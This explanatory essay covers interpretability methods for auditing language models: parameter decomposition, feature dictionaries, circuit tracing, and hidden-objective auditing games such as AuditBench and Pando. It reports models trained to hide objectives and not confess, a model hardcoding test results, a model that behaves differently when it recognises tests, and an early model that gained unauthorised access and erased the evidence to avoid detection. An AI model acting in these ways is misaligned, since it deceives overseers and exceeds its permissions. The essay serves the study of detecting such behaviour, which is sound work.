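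The bracket example gives the best support. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. But when the researchers removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. The subcomponents would therefore have seemed unnecessary in an ordinary faithfulness test. When the researchers instead ablated the rest in the most damaging way, removing the subcomponents lowered the probability to 0.021, in line with the original model. One likely reason is that switching off the rest also switches off whatever promotes other answers, so the circuit no longer needs the parts that normally outweigh those answers.

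The evidence against circuits found by other methods is weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their own graphs, each fitted to one prompt, and inferred that masks learned by other methods are "very unlikely" to survive similar attacks. But most circuit searches use many prompts, which makes it harder to find a small set of parts that gives the right answer by accident.

The two kinds of pruning also differed in more than the adversarial search. For "her", the penalty on importance was about 11 times as strong in the run that found six subcomponents. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because it was only twice as strong for the bracket and the graphs still had 14 and 158 subcomponents. The loss may also have contributed. It rewarded any increase in the probability of the chosen token, even far beyond the model's own 0.586, which favours dropping everything that supports a rival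 answer. ACDC overshot in a similar way when its target was the logit difference. Pruning with KL divergence and no adversarial search would show how much of the problem comes from the target.

A circuit can also fail an adversarial test merely because the search accumulates noise. Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents each add a little noise to a logit difference, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. Ablating them by random amounts typically shifts the total by about 0.3, but an adversarial search can shift it by 5 by removing only the positive ones. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. When they evaluate the full decomposition, they make the search use the same ablation for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise on any single text. They can't do this for a graph of one prompt, so there they let the search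 control only subcomponents that already mattered on that prompt. Some of the collapse to below 0.0005 may still come from this noise.

Researchers also often make a narrower claim about their published circuits. When they replace the rest of the model with activations from contrast prompts, they claim only that the circuit is enough under that replacement. An adversarial failure would refute the stronger claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant, but not this narrower one. Such failures may be common, since many of the sampled circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked in image classifiers broke under small changes to the input.

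A direct test would be to take a well-studied circuit, such as the one for indirect objects, and search for the most damaging mixture of clean and contrast activations outside it, using the same mixture for many sentences. Running the same search on compiled models, whose complete circuits are known, would show how much damage noise alone can do.

For now, the results give good reason to doubt that a small circuit is complete, but much weaker reason to doubt the parts it contains. The six subcomponents for "her" correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the graph of 150, and they also produced "her" when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady".

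### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked as intended and needed no training.

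The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had used the subcomponent to find those examples, so the decomposition contributed to LoRA's result too.

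They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and a better one might cause fewer side effects. The edit shows that a person can use a subcomponent to change the model predictably, but fine-tuning is still better when there are enough examples.

### Cost, tuning and repeatability

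The model in these experiments is about half the size of GPT-2 small, but decomposing it took a lot of computation. Going by the published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself. It trained on a quarter as many tokens, so by a rough estimate training it took twice as much computation as training the model. The search for damaging ablations adds to this. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text an analyst cares about, which might take much less computation but would miss subcomponents used on other text.

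Decomposing a new model usually requires changing at least six settings. The most sensitive is the weight of the importance penalty. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents matter at once. The learning rates for the decomposition and the adversarial search also need careful tuning.

The number of available subcomponents matters less. When the researchers varied it from half to four times the usual number, the method always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them. This count was made somewhat differently from the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features available to them. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

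However, the method does not find the same subcomponents every time. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole subcomponents and about 0.5 for the read and write directions separately. The output directions of ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. That is possible, but a claim about one subcomponent should still be checked in a second run, just as a claim about one transcoder feature should be checked in a second dictionary.

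### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, whereas a mechanism can involve several matrices and layers. VPD therefore has an optional last stage that groups subcomponents which matter on the same tokens. It starts with each one in its own group and merges pairs to reduce the cost

$$\sum_i s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k+\alpha\,n_i\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $n_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the information needed to name the groups in use at each token, which falls when subcomponents that occur together share a group. The second penalises large groups, because a whole group counts as active even if only one member matters.

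The analyst sets the balance with $\alpha$. In a decomposition with 10,000 groups, if two subcomponents matter equally often and coincide half the time, merging them lowers the objective only when $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. The limit rises to about 60 if they coincide 90% of the time. Different values of $\alpha$ can therefore group the same subcomponents into different mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

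One of the groups they found combines a subcomponent in the second layer with two in the third, and all three respond to opening angle brackets. But they rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were readable without them. The procedure also counts subcomponents as coinciding only when they matter at the same token. In an induction head, the query acts at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so the two might never matter at the same token. The procedure would then leave them in separate groups.

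## Auditing a model with both kinds of method

An auditor looks for unwanted computations that nobody has described yet, so a target-conditioned search has no target behaviour to start from. Suppose a model gives worse advice to people who mention a certain employer. A search for the circuit behind its advice will miss this unless some of the prompts mention that employer.

An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular behaviour can start with methods that don't need one to be named. These return candidates, such as an unusually active feature or a group of answers that share a feature. A readable label doesn't show that the model uses the feature or that using it does harm, but the auditor can then test both with target-conditioned methods. Cho and colleagues recommend this order for their groups of answers, and it works equally well for features, groups of text or pieces of weight matrices.

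### A procedure in eight steps

1. Choose prompts that resemble the model's real use, add some unusual ones, and set a share aside for the final tests.
2. Search them for features or clusters without naming a behaviour.
3. Select a few candidates and read the text that activates them, including weak activations.
4. Turn each candidate into a target, with a contrast prompt that changes only the suspected cause.
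5. Trace the circuit for that target.
6. Intervene on the circuit and on random parts of the same size.
7. Repeat the tests on the prompts set aside.
8. Report what the audit did not cover.

The third step is the hardest to do well, since a dictionary can have millions of features and most active ones are harmless. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank features by

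$$\text{score}(f)=\bar a_f\,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. With natural logarithms, a feature that averages 10 but is active on half of all tokens scores 6.9. One that averages only 2 but is active on one token in 200 scores 10.6, so it ranks higher.

Comparing the model with related models can also narrow the list. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on several models at once. A new model needs only a linear map into this shared dictionary, plus a second dictionary for whatever the shared one can't reconstruct. The researchers planted odd objectives in two models, such as promoting the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy. Intervening while the models were running removed the objective in all six combinations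 of model and objective. However, the researchers had added each objective as a small LoRA, which may be easier to isolate than something a model learned during its main training.

### An illustrative case

The following case and all its figures are invented. A company has fine-tuned an open model to review changes to its software. The model reads the author's job title and the code, then answers "approve" or "reject". With no particular problem in mind, an auditor runs it on 5,000 past changes and applies the same dictionary of features to the model before and after fine-tuning. Two features have become much more active, and their automatic labels are "concealment" and "senior job titles".

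The "concealment" feature activates mostly on interface code for hiding buttons, although its label sounds worse. Suppressing it changes the difference between the "approve" and "reject" logits by 0.03, no more than suppressing equally active random features does, so the auditor stops investigating it.

The other feature suggests a target, the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "reject", and a contrast prompt that keeps the code but replaces "principal engineer" with "junior engineer". On changes with a known bug, the logit difference is 1.8 for the principal engineer and −0.6 for the junior one. Patching the feature's activation from the junior run into the principal run lowers the difference from 1.8 to 0, which closes three quarters of the 2.4 gap between the two prompts. An attribution graph connects the job title to the feature and the feature to "approve", with some of the remaining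 influence passing through error terms.

The lead could still be false, so the auditor runs several checks that might reject it.

| Check | Result that would reject the lead | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Use an equally long job title without seniority | Approval rises just as much | No rise |
| Suppress random features that are equally active | The logit difference falls just as much | It falls by 0.02 to 0.05 |
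| Repeat with a second dictionary | No feature has a similar effect | One lowers the difference by 1.6 |
| Try 300 new changes with bugs | Approval doesn't depend on the title | 58% approved for senior authors, 29% for junior |
| Suppress the feature on the new changes | Approval stays the same | 33% for senior authors, 28% for junior |
| Suppress it on changes without bugs | Reviews get much worse | Accuracy falls by 1 point |

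The auditor can now report that the model is more lenient towards senior authors and that this feature accounts for most of the effect. The remaining gap of 5 points may come from another path or from chance. Showing the model the same code under different job titles would have revealed the bias with far less work, but the auditor got the idea of testing job titles from the feature search.

The report should also describe the search's coverage. A behaviour that occurs on 0.06% of prompts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 random ones. If the auditor checks that many and never sees a particular behaviour, it is probably rarer than 0.06% on prompts from the same source, provided the auditor would have recognised it. The search could still easily miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. The report should state which kinds of prompt and which layers the search left out, how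 much of the activations the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and which candidates remain untested.

### The hidden-objective game

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to judge because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one such auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the network that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective.

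*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. This is good evidence that features can lead people to an objective they haven't heard of, but weaker evidence that the teams needed them, because four teams with several techniques are too few to separate the contribution of each. People can't play again once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language models as auditors.

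### Interpretability tools against plain questioning

AuditBench makes the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

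With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used another language model to write many varied openings, let the target continue them, and showed the agent the results. Three versions of this approach succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. The five tools that read or changed activations helped only on some targets:

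| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change from the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Also being penalised for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also being penalised for confessing | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target, but they did make a difference with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model failed to detect this scepticism in 15 of 16 runs. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only sampled text.

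In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found clearly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent didn't turn them into a target. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might do better, so not all of the weak results are due to the quality of the features.

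AuditBench doesn't include circuit tracing, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or safety policies. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten labelled fields. Some copies explained their rule honestly, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a false one. The auditor saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

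| Extra information | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision rules that fit the examples | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

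When the model was honest, asking it worked best. Otherwise, RelP helped by 4 to 5 points, while features and circuits gave no reliable gain. The method in the last row, which ignores the model's internals and tries rules that fit the ten examples, almost matched RelP when the explanations were false. This makes RelP's advantage look smaller, although the other method was given the form of the rules, and RelP was better at identifying which fields mattered.

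Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2% of the variation in the autoencoder methods' scores. An active feature for "logging is off" shows that the model has read the field, but the feature may be active even if the decision doesn't depend on that field.

The study is also a warning about the comparison that an audit needs. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

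$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool adds about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If asking the model already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help an ideal auditor. A test of a tool that leaves out questioning may therefore credit the tool with something the model would have said anyway.

Cywiński and colleagues found the same ranking in models trained to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Their best technique in every setting was to write the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor guess the secret, but less. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which makes this task easier than finding an unknown behaviour.

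### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Researchers planted the behaviour in all these models, and how they did so can matter as much as the tool. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, the models showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied greatly. It was often lower when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, and usually much lower when they trained a new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can make a behaviour unusually easy to find. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because these gave little valid signal.

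*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that, in models trained on medical questions, a planted behaviour's realism correlates with how easily auditors find it. That link may not be causal, so meeting the proposed criteria for realism doesn't guarantee a fair test.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that were not deliberately planted in the model. Its pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations. A second model flags unexpected answers, edits the prompts and measures how often the behaviour changes. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 answers.

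Karvonen and colleagues then gave an agent the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. Neither did access to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, or to natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions included a direct statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

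This is the most relevant negative result for audits of real models, but it covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded patching and steering because an agent that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against stopping at the third step of the procedure, but not against the interventions that follow. CHIVE is also an alternative way to search for behaviours that nobody named in advance. It uses only the model's answers, and each full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

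### What developers found in their own models

Anthropic's system cards contain the clearest published examples of features used in audits of released models. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, examined whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes features for whether a scenario is artificial, which became active on emails designed to provoke the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

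Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. With the features suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. The audit followed the order of the procedure, from a feature to an intervention to a change in behaviour, and it changed how far the ordinary tests could be trusted.

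Anthropic experimented with using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic used features to monitor training, according to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*. An automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its activations, and some of these showed the model manipulating people or getting round security measures. The summary also mentions that steering with directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, the opposite of what an auditor relying on the labels would probably have predicted.

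Anthropic's more recent audits also use natural language autoencoders. One network describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to name a behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, recount two findings:

- During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.
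- An early version of Mythos Preview gained access rights it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Such descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but readers also believe them more easily. Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false claims and take too much compute to produce for every token of a long transcript. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, but points out that the score compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the claims are true. In an experiment by Chalnev that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites, descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers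 trained on the same activations sorted them into categories better than the describing network did.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more than the text does. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong auditor might not need the descriptions for these questions.

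Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. That judgement is about the model as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises that earlier card as thorough but considers some of its verdicts too confident, partly because the models judging Claude come largely from the same family and may share its assumptions. Outsiders also can't check the findings about features, because that requires access to the models' activations.

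### Known and unknown concepts

If an auditor already knows what to look for, a dictionary is usually the wrong tool. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classifiers did no better with sparse autoencoder features than with the model's activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

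Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start from a concept that someone has specified. A dictionary can't be expected to do best on them, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Its advantage is listing concepts nobody asked for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept the auditor already has in mind. They cite a study that used features to find out what makes people click on headlines, and Lindsey and colleagues' work on how Claude does arithmetic.

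The distinction is sound and fits the auditor's problem, but it shows only that dictionaries have an advantage over probes. In an audit, the main alternative to dictionaries is a language model that writes varied prompts or reads thousands of answers, which can also find things nobody specified. The agents in AuditBench and Pando were not told the planted behaviour, so both also tested discovery, and features still added little.

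Features are more useful when a model's answers don't reveal a problem, as when the model recognises a test and behaves well. In Sonnet 4.5, features revealed something that the answers would not have shown. Once a feature has suggested such a concept, the auditor can write labelled examples of it and train a probe, which will probably detect it better than the feature does.
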